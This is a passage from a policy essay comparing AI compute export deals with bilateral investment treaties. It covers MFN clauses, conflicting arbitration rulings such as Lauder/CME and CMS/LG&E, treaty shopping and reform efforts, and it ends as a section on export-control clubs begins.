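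If the draft becomes law, a Gulf state might need Beijing's permission to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centres. This would make China a less convenient alternative and could weaken the host's position in talks with Washington. The effect may be modest, because the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and the draft exempts technology that is already public. A host could still download a published Chinese model and run it on American chips without choosing between the two suppliers.

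### Does it matter that one supplier writes every deal?

There is a good argument that shopping is a minor problem for compute deals. The United States controls most of the world's advanced chips, so a developer that moves from Abu Dhabi to Doha still uses chips that Washington approved. If the terms differ, Washington set them that way and can change them. Strict terms might even spread without pressure, because a company with data centres in several countries would prefer to follow one standard.

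The usual fear about regulatory competition is a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. The law professor William Cary made the classic case in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), arguing that Delaware had raised revenue from incorporation fees by offering company managers lax rules, and that other American states had followed. His critics, notably Ralph Winter, replied that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had a reason to choose good rules. This defence works poorly for AI safety because, while investors lose money when a company is badly run, most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on strangers.

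Cary's argument does not fully apply to compute deals either. Delaware writes its own company law, but a host state does not write the conditions in an American licence, so it can't loosen them by itself. It can still compete by passing no AI law of its own or by making inspections difficult. If inspections are difficult, a breach could be much less likely to be caught there than at a data centre elsewhere with the same licence conditions.

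Researchers have tested whether companies move to escape pollution rules. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe et al., 1995) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that such rules had large effects on trade or on where companies built plants. One reason was that compliance made up a small part of most industries' costs. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) found a stronger effect in data on American trade with Canada and Mexico. The industries whose compliance costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. Both findings fit the invented example, in which the developer accepts cheap tests but leaves to avoid an expensive delay.

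The more hopeful theory is the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to companies' operations worldwide. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to vary their products.

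Control over chips gives the United States an equivalent of Europe's large market. It is much weaker on regulatory capacity and political will, because BIS has few people who could judge a model and the published US deals contain no safety standard that could spread. Developers can also move training elsewhere, which they can't do with Europe's consumers, although this matters less when the same supplier controls the chips at the new site.

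Whether companies would follow one standard everywhere depends on what the standard requires. A developer that has paid to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons can use the results in every country, so testing could spread easily. Limits on release are easier to confine to one place. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and released them elsewhere. A developer could likewise withhold a model from a host state with strict rules and release it in other countries.

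American policy in 2026 supports both sides of the argument. The November rule changed the terms for data centres in every foreign country within days, faster than any group of separate regulators could have. But four months earlier the same government had removed the licence requirement for chosen buyers in the UAE, and a week after announcing the rule it agreed to a capped deal with Qatar. These differences reflect what each partner had to offer and what American officials wanted at the time.

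Calling the United States "one supplier" is also a simplification, because more than one agency can shape its export rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A company that dislikes one agency's terms may find a more sympathetic official in another.

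The opposing case is correct that Washington could prevent most shopping for lighter terms on American chips, and the November rule is good evidence of that power. But that rule addressed Chinese access, a security problem on which the House had voted almost unanimously. Safety conditions have no comparable support so far. If Washington did impose them, companies might find it cheaper to lobby for exemptions than to relocate. Morrison Foerster has already advised clients to consider raising concerns about the November rule before comments close on 19 January 2027, and it names the 12 million threshold as one of the main points to contest.

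## Why did thousands of separate investment treaties come to look alike?

Since 1959, governments have signed almost 3,000 bilateral investment treaties, and most make the same core promises even though no global treaty required it. If whatever made these treaties similar also applies to compute deals, the safety conditions in those deals could become similar without any central authority.

### What an investment treaty promises

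A bilateral investment treaty protects companies from either country that invest in the other. *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (Guzman, 1998) sets out the terms of the American model treaty ("LDCs" are less developed countries). The state receiving the investment must treat a foreign investor at least as well as its own companies or those of any third country, whichever it treats better. It must also give the investor "fair and equitable treatment" and let profits leave the country. It can expropriate property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. The model also counts contracts and licences as investments, so a government that promises a mining company low taxes in a contract and then raises them may have broken the treaty as well as the contract.

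If a government cancels a foreign company's licence to run a waterworks, the company can file a claim at a body such as the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. *Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) explains that the company doesn't need its own government's approval and that the host government can't stop the case. Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. If the tribunal finds a breach, it can order the host government to pay damages.

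Most states pay the arbitration awards against them, according to Poulsen's *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015). If a state refuses, the investor can try to seize its assets in other countries under two international conventions. Argentina held out until the United States suspended its trade benefits and tried to block its credit from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, then paid five American companies half a billion dollars. The sums can be very large for a small state. A 2003 dispute cost the Czech government more than $350 million, as much as its entire health budget. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists 1,463 known cases up to the end of 2025 in its *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026).

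An investor who gains from a strict investment treaty has money at stake and a right to bring a case. A safety condition in a compute deal would have no such claimant, because a testing duty benefits members of the public in many countries, who may never learn that a developer skipped the test. Even if compute deals copied each other's wording, they would lack the private enforcement that gives investment treaties much of their force.

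### From one treaty to 2,861

Until the middle of the twentieth century, capital-exporting states relied on customary international law, which they took to require full compensation for seized property. Developing countries rejected this rule as they became independent. In 1973 the UN General Assembly voted 108 to one for a resolution that let each state decide how much to pay.

West Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959, and West Germany concluded 46 more between 1962 and 1972. Poulsen notes that the early treaties sent disputes to adjudication between the two governments. Investors gained their own right to arbitration later, and that right makes modern treaties powerful. The United States signed its first treaty only in 1982, with Egypt.

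States rarely signed more than 20 investment treaties a year until the mid-1980s, but they averaged over 100 a year in the 1990s. By then the Latin American debt crisis and shrinking aid had persuaded many governments that they needed foreign investment to grow. UNCTAD's *International Investment Agreements Navigator* now lists 2,861 bilateral treaties, of which 2,235 are in force. UNCTAD's *International investment agreements database update* (2026) gives a total of 3,369 at the end of 2025, including broader economic agreements with investment terms. New bilateral treaties have become much rarer. UNCTAD (2025) reports at least 17 in 2024, and most new agreements that year operated alongside older ones.

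Attempts at a single treaty did much worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drafted a convention on protecting foreign property in 1967 but never opened it for signature. In May 1995 its ministers decided to negotiate a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. They hoped to finish by mid-1997 and then let other countries join, according to Witherell's *The OECD Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. In April 1998 a report by the chairman of the talks, OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1998), still described "significant progress". But Jackson's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* describes intense opposition from non-governmental organisations, which helped push ministers to postpone further talks that month. France withdrew in October, and on 3 December the OECD announced that negotiations had ceased.

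While those talks lasted, pairs of states signed several hundred bilateral treaties, which is good evidence that separate deals can be faster than a common one. But most of these treaties were between states in unequal positions. Guzman found that no two developed countries had signed one by 1996. Compute deals have so far followed a similar pattern, since the United States attaches terms to chips for Gulf buyers who need its permission, and far fewer to chips for Britain or Japan. If safety conditions spread the same way, they could reach many dependent buyers and still miss the states with frontier developers.

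### Why did host states sign?

Many governments that voted against full compensation at the UN were promising it in bilateral treaties during the same years. Guzman explains this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains from a choice that leaves all of them worse off when they all make it. In an invented example, two host states compete for 100 units of foreign investment. Without treaties, each attracts 50 units and keeps 20% of their value through taxes and other demands, which gives it 10. A state that signs a treaty can keep only 15%, because it can no longer change the terms after the investor has built the factory. But if it signs alone, the added security attracts 90 of the 100 units. The table shows the value that one state keeps in each case.

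| | Its rival does not sign | Its rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| It does not sign | 10 | 2 |
| It signs | 13.5 | 7.5 |

Signing is better whatever the rival does, so both sign and each ends up with 7.5 instead of 10. They could avoid the loss by refusing together, as they tried to do at the UN.

The argument assumes that investors would not respond to the treaties by investing much more in total. If the treaties raised total investment in the two states from 100 units to more than about 133, each would keep more than 10 after signing and there would be no trap. Guzman acknowledges that this is an empirical question and offers only reasons to think the assumption plausible, such as cheap labour that investors can't find in rich countries. *The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* (Montt, 2007) rejects the dilemma. States joined one after another over decades, and the paper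 argues that each new member made a common system more useful to the others, as with a telephone network.

Elkins and colleagues tested whether competition drove the spread of investment treaties. They followed about 6,800 pairs of countries from 1958 through 1999, when the pairs signed about 1,130 treaties. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which pairs without a treaty sign one. They identified a host's competitors in three ways: as countries that sold to the same export markets, exported the same products, or had similar workforces and infrastructure.

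On all three measures, hosts signed sooner when their competitors had signed more. The effect was largest for countries exporting the same products, where one more treaty per competitor, on a weighted average, went with an 11% higher rate of signing. If competitors averaged 15 treaties instead of none, the rate would be almost five times as high (1.11¹⁵). There was no sign that countries copied others with the same religion, language or colonial past. Countries that mainly exported oil, metals or ores signed more slowly, which also fits the theory, because companies that extract these resources have fewer countries to choose from than manufacturers do.

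Some of their results fit less well. Hosts with a good reputation for law and order were more likely to sign, although they should have needed the treaties least. Hosts drawing on IMF credit signed at about a 40% higher rate, which may reflect pressure from lenders. Rivals may also have signed around the same time because the same advisers visited them all, and a statistical model can only partly rule this out.

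Poulsen doubts that the treaties brought much investment for countries to compete for. A 1991 World Bank survey found that they played little or no role in investors' decisions, and most political risk insurers rarely found them relevant. In IISD's *An interview with Lauge Poulsen, author of Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2016), he says that many of the officials who signed for developing countries regarded the treaties as "diplomatic tokens of goodwill" with no real legal force. In *When the claim hits* (2013), Poulsen and Aisbett found that governments often ignored the risks until an investor brought a claim against them. In *Diplomats Want Treaties*, they add that diplomats also had a self-interested motive, because negotiations gave them travel, prestige and larger budgets.

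These accounts are more compatible than the debate between them suggests, because a government can hurry to match its rivals for a benefit that turns out to be small. Competition better explains when states signed, while Poulsen's account better explains why so many accepted the terms with so little scrutiny.

Host states also compete for chips, and unlike an investment treaty, a chip licence brings an obvious and immediate benefit. This should make many hosts willing to accept a safety condition if Washington insisted. But the Gulf states have energy and capital, which makes them in some ways more like the copper exporters than the countries competing for shoe factories, so they may be best able to refuse.

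Poulsen's findings also suggest that conditions that hosts accept without much thought may not last. After losing cases or facing controversial claims, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela left ICSID, and South Africa began ending its treaties. A host that signed a halt clause as a gesture of goodwill might also withdraw the first time it received an order to switch off a model.

### How the texts converged

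States seldom drafted an investment treaty from scratch. The United States began its programme by preparing a model treaty, and although partners could negotiate, it accepted only small changes. European governments had their own models, many of which drew on the OECD's abandoned 1967 draft. Elkins and colleagues write that by the late 1980s the home countries of large multinational companies had nearly converged on one text. They describe developing countries as "price-takers" that could accept the standard terms or go without a treaty.

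Caribbean states tried to bargain together. Their regional organisation, CARICOM, issued guidelines telling members to keep the right to set compensation themselves and to impose conditions on investors, such as using local suppliers. Jamaica was a member when CARICOM adopted the guidelines, but in the late 1980s and early 1990s it signed treaties that contradicted them, including treaties with Britain, Germany and the United States.

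Countries then kept copying treaties even where there was little capital to compete for. In 2001 France financed a round of talks, mainly among French-speaking countries, at which 20 participants concluded 42 treaties. Elkins and colleagues wonder how much capital was ever likely to flow from Burkina Faso to Chad. The participants would have struggled to negotiate so many treaties at one meeting without a standard text.

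A model clause could make safety conditions similar for the same reasons, without a world treaty. Capital-exporting states all wanted to protect their investors for decades, so their model treaties had the same purpose. The obstacle is that the United States, as the compute supplier, has not published a model safety clause or shown that it wants one in every deal.

### Did the treaties become one system?

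Almost every investment treaty has a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to give one partner terms as good as those given to any other. If Spain promises Argentine investors most-favoured-nation treatment and later offers Chilean investors faster compensation, the Argentines can claim it too.

Schill's *The Multilateralization of International Investment Law* (2009) argues that these clauses helped make separate bilateral treaties work like a multilateral system with common principles. A state will find it difficult to give one partner's investors weaker protection, because those investors can borrow better terms from its other treaties. Companies can also restructure to come under a favourable treaty, and tribunals rely heavily on each other's earlier decisions.

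The argument is strongest for basic promises such as compensation, which were similar to begin with. It is weaker for the procedure an investor must follow, as two disputes show.

Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine investor, brought a claim against Spain. The treaty between Argentina and Spain required six months of negotiation and then 18 months in the Spanish courts before arbitration, according to New York Law Journal's *Establishing Jurisdiction Through a Most-Favored-Nation Clause* (2005). Maffezini had not gone to the courts. He pointed out that Spain's treaty with Chile let Chilean investors go to arbitration without going to court first, and claimed the same treatment. The tribunal agreed in January 2000. It later found Spain liable, according to IISD's *Maffezini v. Spain*.

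Plama, a Cypriot company that had bought shares in a Bulgarian oil refinery, tried to go further. The 1987 treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation. Plama argued that the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause let it use the broader ICSID arbitration in Bulgaria's other treaties. In 2005 the tribunal refused, holding that the clause did not cover dispute settlement, according to Reinisch's introductory note in *International Legal Materials* (2005). Plama could still continue under the Energy Charter Treaty. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Plama Consortium Limited v. Republic of Bulgaria* (2009) puts its claims at about $300 million.

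The facts partly explain the different outcomes. Spain had already agreed to arbitrate disputes like Maffezini's, so he was only skipping a step, whereas Plama wanted a kind of arbitration that Bulgaria had never offered Cypriot investors. But the tribunals also started from different presumptions about what states mean when they sign such a clause. Some later tribunals have followed one presumption and some the other.

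Simon Batifort and J. Benton Heath object to Schill's approach more generally, arguing that tribunals should look closely at the wording of each most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause instead of assuming they all do the same thing. In *MFN Clauses as Bilateral Commitments to Multilateralism*, Schill (2018) replied by defending the clauses as a deliberate choice of equal treatment. Tribunals have also reached conflicting results on almost identical wording, which is hard to reconcile with a single system. Schill is probably right that the treaty network is far more uniform than its bilateral form suggests, but model treaties can explain much of this, since an MFN clause changes less when the treaties already have similar terms.

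### Which way would the clause pull in a compute deal?

Most-favoured-nation clauses raised protection in investment treaties because investors, who benefit from protection, used them to claim better terms. In a compute deal, a chip buyer would use the same clause to claim fewer duties.

Suppose the United States has three compute deals, with safety conditions at strictness levels 3, 2 and 1. Level 1 requires a developer to test its models, level 2 adds incident reporting, and level 3 adds halting at a risk threshold. If each buyer can claim the best terms given to anyone, the first two will ask for the third buyer's terms, and all three deals will fall to level 1. The table compares this with an investment treaty and with a reversed promise, under which each buyer agrees to match the strictest terms any other buyer has accepted.

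| Who can claim what | Levels as signed | Levels after claims |
|---|---|---|
| Investors claim the most protection | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Chip buyers claim the fewest duties | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| The supplier claims the strictest duties | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

All three clauses make the terms uniform, but the second does so by removing two-thirds of the strictest deal.

Real deals have several terms, which can make the result even worse. If one deal has strict testing and light reporting, and another has light testing and strict reporting, each buyer could claim the lighter version of both and end up with a more lenient package than the supplier had agreed to in either deal.

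The ordinary clause can still be defended because it makes concessions expensive for the supplier. Suppose all three deals start at level 3 and the supplier values each level in each deal at $1 billion. A buyer offers $4 billion in investment to have its own deal cut to level 1. Without the clause, the cut costs the supplier $2 billion, so it accepts. With the clause, it must also cut the other two deals, which brings the cost to $6 billion, so it refuses. The supplier could also cite the clause as a reason for refusing. But if the buyer offers $7 billion, the supplier accepts and all three deals drop to level 1. The clause would therefore make concessions less common but much more damaging.

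That protection also depends on starting with strict deals, which Washington has not done. The UAE rule of July 2026 contains no safety conditions. If a later Saudi licence combined a testing duty with a broad most-favoured-nation clause, Humain could ask for G42's terms and the duty might disappear immediately. The American model investment treaty limits its most-favoured-nation promise to investors "in like situations". Similar wording would let Washington argue that Humain and G42 are different, but somebody would have to decide whether they were.

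No published compute deal has a most-favoured-nation clause, but host states have reason to want one, and the UAE obtained a related promise in its nuclear agreement with the United States. The reverse promise, in which a host agrees to match any stricter terms the United States negotiates elsewhere, would suit safety conditions much better. Hosts would be wary of it, because the United States could agree very strict terms with a small country that wanted only a few hundred chips and had no frontier developer, then demand the same terms from the UAE. A host might accept the promise if it covered only deals above a certain size.

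## Why did similar investment treaties still produce conflicting rulings?

Investment treaties had similar wording because they were based on model texts, but each dispute went to newly appointed arbitrators, who interpreted that wording for themselves. In September 2001, two tribunals ruled ten days apart on the same events in the Czech Republic. One awarded the investor nothing, while the other held the state liable for destroying a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

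### One television station, two tribunals

In the early 1990s Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, wanted to invest in the Czech Republic's first nationwide private television station. The regulator, the Media Council, gave the licence to a Czech company, CET 21, in which Lauder had planned to take a large stake. According to IISD's *CME v. Czech Republic, Lauder v. Czech Republic* (2011), politicians objected to so much foreign capital in the licence holder. Lauder and CET 21 therefore formed a second company, CNTS. CET 21 gave it the exclusive right to use the licence, and Lauder provided the money. Their station, TV Nova, soon became very popular and profitable.

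In 1996 the Council began proceedings against CNTS for broadcasting without a licence. CNTS and CET 21 then rewrote their agreements so that CET 21 was clearly the broadcaster and CNTS only supplied services. By early 1999 Vladimír Železný, who ran both companies, wanted to end the exclusive arrangement. At CET 21's request, the Council stated in a letter on 15 March that a broadcaster's relations with its service companies should not be exclusive. CNTS dismissed Železný in April. On 5 August CET 21 cancelled the contract because CNTS had failed to send it the next day's programme list, and CNTS lost almost all its business.

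Two weeks later Lauder filed a claim under the Czech Republic's treaty with the United States. CME, the Dutch company through which he held 99% of CNTS, filed another in February 2000 under the Czech treaty with the Netherlands. Both claims alleged the same five breaches, including expropriation and a failure to provide fair and equitable treatment.

In Lauder's own case, heard in London, Briner, Cutler and Klein's *Final Award* (2001) found one breach, in 1993, when the Council went back on its approval of a direct stake in CET 21. The tribunal awarded no damages because it considered the breach too remote from the collapse six years later. The Stockholm tribunal found for CME on all five claims. Kühn, Schwebel and Brownlie's *Final Award* (2003) ordered the Czech Republic to pay $269.8 million plus 10% simple interest from February 2000. Three years of interest added about $82 million,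 which brought the total to more than $350 million.

| Question | London tribunal (US treaty) | Stockholm tribunal (Dutch treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| Were the 1996 proceedings legitimate? | Yes, the Council had reason to suspect a breach of the media law | No, the Council used them to coerce the investor into giving up its exclusive rights |
| What was the letter of March 1999? | An opinion without legal effect | A threat, written in collusion with Železný |
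| What destroyed the business? | A private company's decision to cancel a contract | The Council's acts, whose result it must have foreseen |
| Must a state benefit from an expropriation? | Yes | No |

Only the last disagreement has much to do with the treaties' wording. The Dutch treaty prohibited any measure "depriving, directly or indirectly" an investor of its investment, without using the word "expropriation", and the Stockholm tribunal relied on this broader language. IISD notes that on most other points the tribunals described the law in similar terms but judged the same conduct differently.

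The two tribunals may also have seen different evidence. The Stockholm tribunal ordered the Czech Republic to hand over the Council's minutes. According to its *Partial Award* (2001), the minutes recorded Železný telling the Council that he wanted the letter in order to harm CNTS. The London tribunal had refused a broad request for documents but ordered copies of some that Lauder's side had already inspected. The Stockholm arbitrators acknowledged that the parties might have presented the facts quite differently in London. Identical treaties would not have removed this cause of conflict.

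The claimants had offered to merge the cases, use the same three arbitrators or treat the London tribunal's finding on breach as binding in Stockholm. The Czech government refused and argued that Lauder should drop one of the claims. Its objection to fighting twice was reasonable, because if each claim had an even chance and the tribunals decided independently, filing both would raise the chance of at least one win from 50% to 75%. But by refusing to coordinate the cases, the government gave up the easiest way to prevent contradictory rulings.

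The Czech Republic then asked the Swedish courts to set the Stockholm award aside, and the Court of Appeal refused. Mondaq's *Swedish Court of Appeal Upholds Conflicting Award in Parallel BIT Arbitration Proceedings* explains that the judges were satisfied that the arbitrators had based their decision on law. It was not the court's job to decide which tribunal had judged the Media Council correctly.

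### One treaty, two readings of an emergency

The conflicting rulings on two claims against Argentina are harder to explain by differences in wording, because both investors, the American companies CMS and LG&E, relied on the same treaty between Argentina and the United States. CMS owned almost 30% of an Argentine gas transport company, and LG&E had invested in gas distributors. Both expected these businesses to charge tariffs set in dollars and adjusted for American inflation. In January 2002, during a severe economic crisis, Argentina converted the tariffs to pesos at one peso to the dollar and ended the adjustments.

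Argentina defended itself under Article XI of the treaty, which allowed each state to take measures necessary to maintain public order or protect "its own essential security interests". According to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), the CMS tribunal rejected this defence in 2005. It applied the general rule of international law on necessity, under which a state must have had no other way to protect itself and must not have contributed substantially to the crisis. Argentina met neither condition. The tribunal also thought the crisis, though severe, fell short of total economic and social collapse. It awarded CMS $133.2 million.

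The LG&E tribunal accepted the defence a year later. In its decision, published by ICSID, it excused Argentina for anything it did between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003. Unemployment had reached almost 25%, nearly half the population was living in poverty, and dozens of people had died in riots. The tribunal held that a government facing such conditions could choose between several responses and did not have to prove that its choice was the only one possible. Argentina still had to pay more than $50 million for losses outside those 17 months, according to IAReporter's *Looking Back*.

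The CMS and LG&E tribunals gave different answers even though they considered the same treaty and the same crisis and shared an arbitrator, Francisco Rezek. ICSID's *Decision on Liability* (2006) lists him in the LG&E case, and Argentina had appointed him in the CMS case.

Argentina applied to annul the CMS award. In 2007 a three-member committee found that the tribunal had made two manifest errors of law. The tribunal had assumed that Article XI had the same requirements as the general rule, and it had never examined whether Argentina met the article's own conditions. The committee wrote that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award. But the committee had narrower powers, and it let the damages stand because the tribunal had applied Article XI, even if badly.

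Sempra, another American investor in Argentine gas, won its case in 2007 on similar reasoning. ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* records that a different committee annulled that award in 2010 because it found that the tribunal had failed to apply Article XI at all. The two committees had reviewed much the same mistake, but only one of them freed Argentina from paying the award.

### Why nobody could settle the disagreement

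Unlike most national legal systems, investment arbitration has no higher court that could eventually have settled what Article XI meant. The parties appoint arbitrators for a single case, and later tribunals may follow or ignore the arbitrators' reasoning. *Annulment of ICSID Awards* (Lise Johnson, 2010) quotes the ICSID Convention's rule that awards "shall not be subject to any appeal". Annulment is available only on a few grounds, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers, and UNCTAD explains that a mere error of fact or law is not one of them. If a committee annuls an award, the parties can start again before a new tribunal, which does not have to accept the committee's reasons.

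Governments had good reasons to make awards final. An appeal takes time and money, and an investor who has waited four years for an award may not survive another four. The Stockholm arbitrators considered differing decisions "a normal fact of forensic life" when different parties litigate the same dispute. That defence is weak when the same man controls both claimants, but more persuasive when the investors are separate, because they may have received different promises from the same government.

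These cases are well known because their rulings conflict so starkly, which means they can't show how often tribunals disagree. Direct contradictions could be rare across all known investment cases. But these cases do show that similar treaty wording is not enough to produce consistent rulings when nobody has the authority to choose between two interpretations.

### Choosing a treaty by choosing a nationality

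Lauder had two chances to win because he held his investment through a company in another country. Some treaties make this very easy. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine*, the claimant was a publisher registered in Lithuania but 99% owned by Ukrainian citizens. It complained that Ukrainian officials had harassed its Ukrainian subsidiary for publishing a book favourable to Yulia Tymoshenko, then an opposition politician. Ukraine objected that its own citizens were using a foreign company to sue it.

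In 2004 two of the three arbitrators allowed the case to go ahead. The treaty protected any company established under Lithuanian law, and the majority would not add an ownership test that the two governments had left out. They also noted that the owners had founded the company before the treaty existed, so they could not have set it up to gain the treaty's protection. The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, disagreed so strongly that he resigned. He argued that the ICSID system existed to protect foreign investment and should not hear disputes between a state and its own nationals. The company eventually lost for other reasons.

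Philip Morris acted more deliberately. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packaging. A Swiss company owned Philip Morris's Australian business at the time, and Australia had no investment treaty with Switzerland. In February 2011 the group transferred the business to Philip Morris Asia in Hong Kong, which had a treaty with Australia. The new owner filed a claim later that year.

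The tribunal refused to hear Philip Morris's case in December 2015. Companies may reorganise to gain a treaty's protection against future risks, but the arbitrators held that doing so once a specific dispute is foreseeable is an abuse of rights. Philip Morris had made the transfer ten months after the announcement, and the tribunal did not accept its claim that tax and other business reasons explained the move. A company that reorganises before a dispute is foreseeable could still succeed.

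States have changed treaties to try to deal with the early planners. A denial-of-benefits clause lets a state refuse protection to a company if outsiders own it and it has no substantial business in its official home country. The clause doesn't always work automatically. Bulgaria invoked one against Plama, the Cypriot company in the refinery dispute, but in 2005 the tribunal held that Bulgaria could use it only against future claims, which was too late to stop Plama's.

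A more direct method is to put a test of real business activity in the definition of an investor. The Netherlands, long a popular base for holding companies, did this in its 2019 model treaty, where the factors include a company's offices, staff and turnover. A shell company with only a postal address would fail the test, although a group with enough at stake could rent an office and hire people to pass it.

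BIS could stop this kind of shopping more easily when it approves each company individually. If G42 became a US company to keep its access to chips, BIS could transfer G42's existing duties to the new company without proving bad faith. The investment cases are more relevant to rules that apply automatically, such as an exemption for every company with its headquarters in a certain country. For such a rule, the Dutch test would be more useful than the abuse doctrine, because officials can check staff and offices more easily than motives.

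### Attempts at repair

In 2017, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) asked a working group to reform how investor-state disputes are settled. The group's most ambitious proposals are a permanent tribunal, which would replace arbitrators appointed for a single case, and a permanent appellate tribunal, which could correct errors like those in the CMS award. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) describes the group's March 2026 session on draft statutes for both. Delegates had still not agreed on the grounds for appeal or how to select the judges. They also repeated that taking part in the talks did not commit their governments to joining the tribunals or even supporting them.

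In *ISDS reform at UNCITRAL* (2026), the International and Comparative Law Research Center, which observes the talks, reported in January that neither the work on arbitration rules nor the work on an investment court had produced concrete results after more than eight years. The plan is to finish in 2027. IISD, in *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026), expects arbitration by temporary tribunals to remain the default unless the talks make meaningful progress.

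The Commission was due to finalise some procedural rules and the statute of a centre to advise states on disputes in the summer of 2026, but neither would create an appeal. Smaller reforms are difficult too. In *ISDS Reform Without Remedy*, Mehranvar (2025) describes states taking opposing positions on denial of benefits and shareholder claims, the two rules most relevant to cases like Lauder's.

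The European Union acted faster by ending treaties. In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled on a claim that Achmea, a Dutch insurer, had brought against Slovakia under the same 1991 treaty that CME had used. The court held that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law. A tribunal might have to interpret EU law, but it could not refer questions to the Court of Justice, which keeps that law uniform. Many tribunals continued to hear cases between EU investors and EU states. In 2020, 23 member states signed an agreement to end about 130 treaties among themselves.

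That agreement also cancelled the treaties' survival clauses. A survival clause, or sunset clause, keeps a treaty's protections in force for existing investments after the treaty ends, often for 10 to 20 years. States that end a treaty together can agree to cancel the clause, but a state that withdraws on its own usually remains bound by it.

The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments, has a 20-year survival clause. Italy left the treaty in 2016, but this did not protect it from a claim that the British oil company Rockhopper brought the following year over Italy's refusal to let it drill near the Adriatic coast. A tribunal awarded Rockhopper about €190 million in 2022. An annulment committee cancelled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator's appointment.

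Many more members have left since, mainly because they feared claims against their climate policies. Germany, France and Poland left in 2023, and Britain and the EU itself left in 2025. EU states have declared that the survival clause does not apply among themselves. Investors from other members, such as Japan, can still rely on it, and in the EU's case it lasts until 2045.

### How far does the comparison hold?

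Investment treaties gave Lauder and CMS rights against a state, which they could enforce before arbitrators the state did not control. In a compute deal, the chip licence instead places duties on the exporter and operator. BIS writes the licence conditions, interprets them and decides whether to punish a breach, and American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Contradictory awards can't arise over a condition that no tribunal has the power to interpret.

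A single interpreter should therefore make compute deals more consistent than investment treaties, at least for conditions in American licences. But BIS belongs to a government that may want to please one host state and put pressure on another. It could accept a brief test report from the first and reject the same report from the second. Such unequal treatment could be as serious as it is under investment treaties, and much harder to notice, because BIS keeps most licensing decisions confidential, whereas the Lauder and CME awards are public and lawyers can compare them line by line.

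The Czech cases become more relevant if safety conditions appear in several instruments. Suppose a licence and the contract between Microsoft and G42 both required G42 to report any "serious incident", and an outsider briefly gained access to a dangerous model but did no harm. BIS might decide that G42 should have reported it, while London arbitrators hearing a claim under the contract might decide the opposite. As in the Czech cases, different people would be judging the same events under two texts, possibly with different evidence.

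The problem would grow if the United States let authorities in the host states interpret the conditions. For example, if authorities in five states each had a 90% chance of deciding that an incident was serious enough to report, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would agree would be about 59%. Sharing their decisions would help, but probably not enough by itself, since investment tribunals have long read each other's awards and still disagree.

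Precise terms would reduce disagreement. Arbitrators had a lot of freedom to interpret "fair and equitable treatment" and "necessary", and a safety authority would have similar freedom with "adequate safeguards". A duty to report within 72 hours, or to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, leaves much less to interpret. However, the Czech tribunals disagreed most sharply about motives and causes, which precise wording can't settle. Similar disputes could arise over whether a developer knew that a model was dangerous or whether a missing safeguard caused an accident.

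A wrong decision to release a model can also be harder to reverse than a wrong investment ruling. The Czech Republic lost money, which a later court could in principle have ordered CME to return. If an authority wrongly decides that a model is safe to release and the developer publishes its weights, no appeal can recall them. An appeals body for compute deals would have to act before release, within days or weeks, and the UN's slow negotiations are a poor model for that.

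Safety conditions could most usefully copy the survival clauses in investment treaties, which can protect investments for 20 years after a treaty ends. A condition in a chip licence, by contrast, can lapse as soon as BIS stops requiring the licence. A survival clause could keep testing duties in force for chips already delivered, although BIS would still need a way to penalise a host that no longer wanted anything from it. Twenty years would be far too long, because a test written for the models of 2026 could be useless within a few years. It would be better to keep the duties in force for the working life of the chips and allow the tests to be revised.

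## How have export-control clubs kept their members in line?

Compute deals depend on export licences, and supplier states have coordinated their licensing since the start of the Cold War. An export-control club is a group of these states that agree to restrict exports of the same goods. CoCom restricted Western technology exports to the communist bloc until 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced it. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods. None of these clubs has a court, so nobody can bring the kind of claim that Lauder and CMS brought, and only the other members can punish a member that breaks the rules.

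The clubs share a basic design. Members agree on a list of goods, and each writes the list into its own law. Many of the goods are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, such as a fermenter that can grow vaccines or anthrax. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. Governments then share some information about their decisions, mainly refusals. The clubs differ most in what a member must do when another member objects to a sale.

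### CoCom's veto

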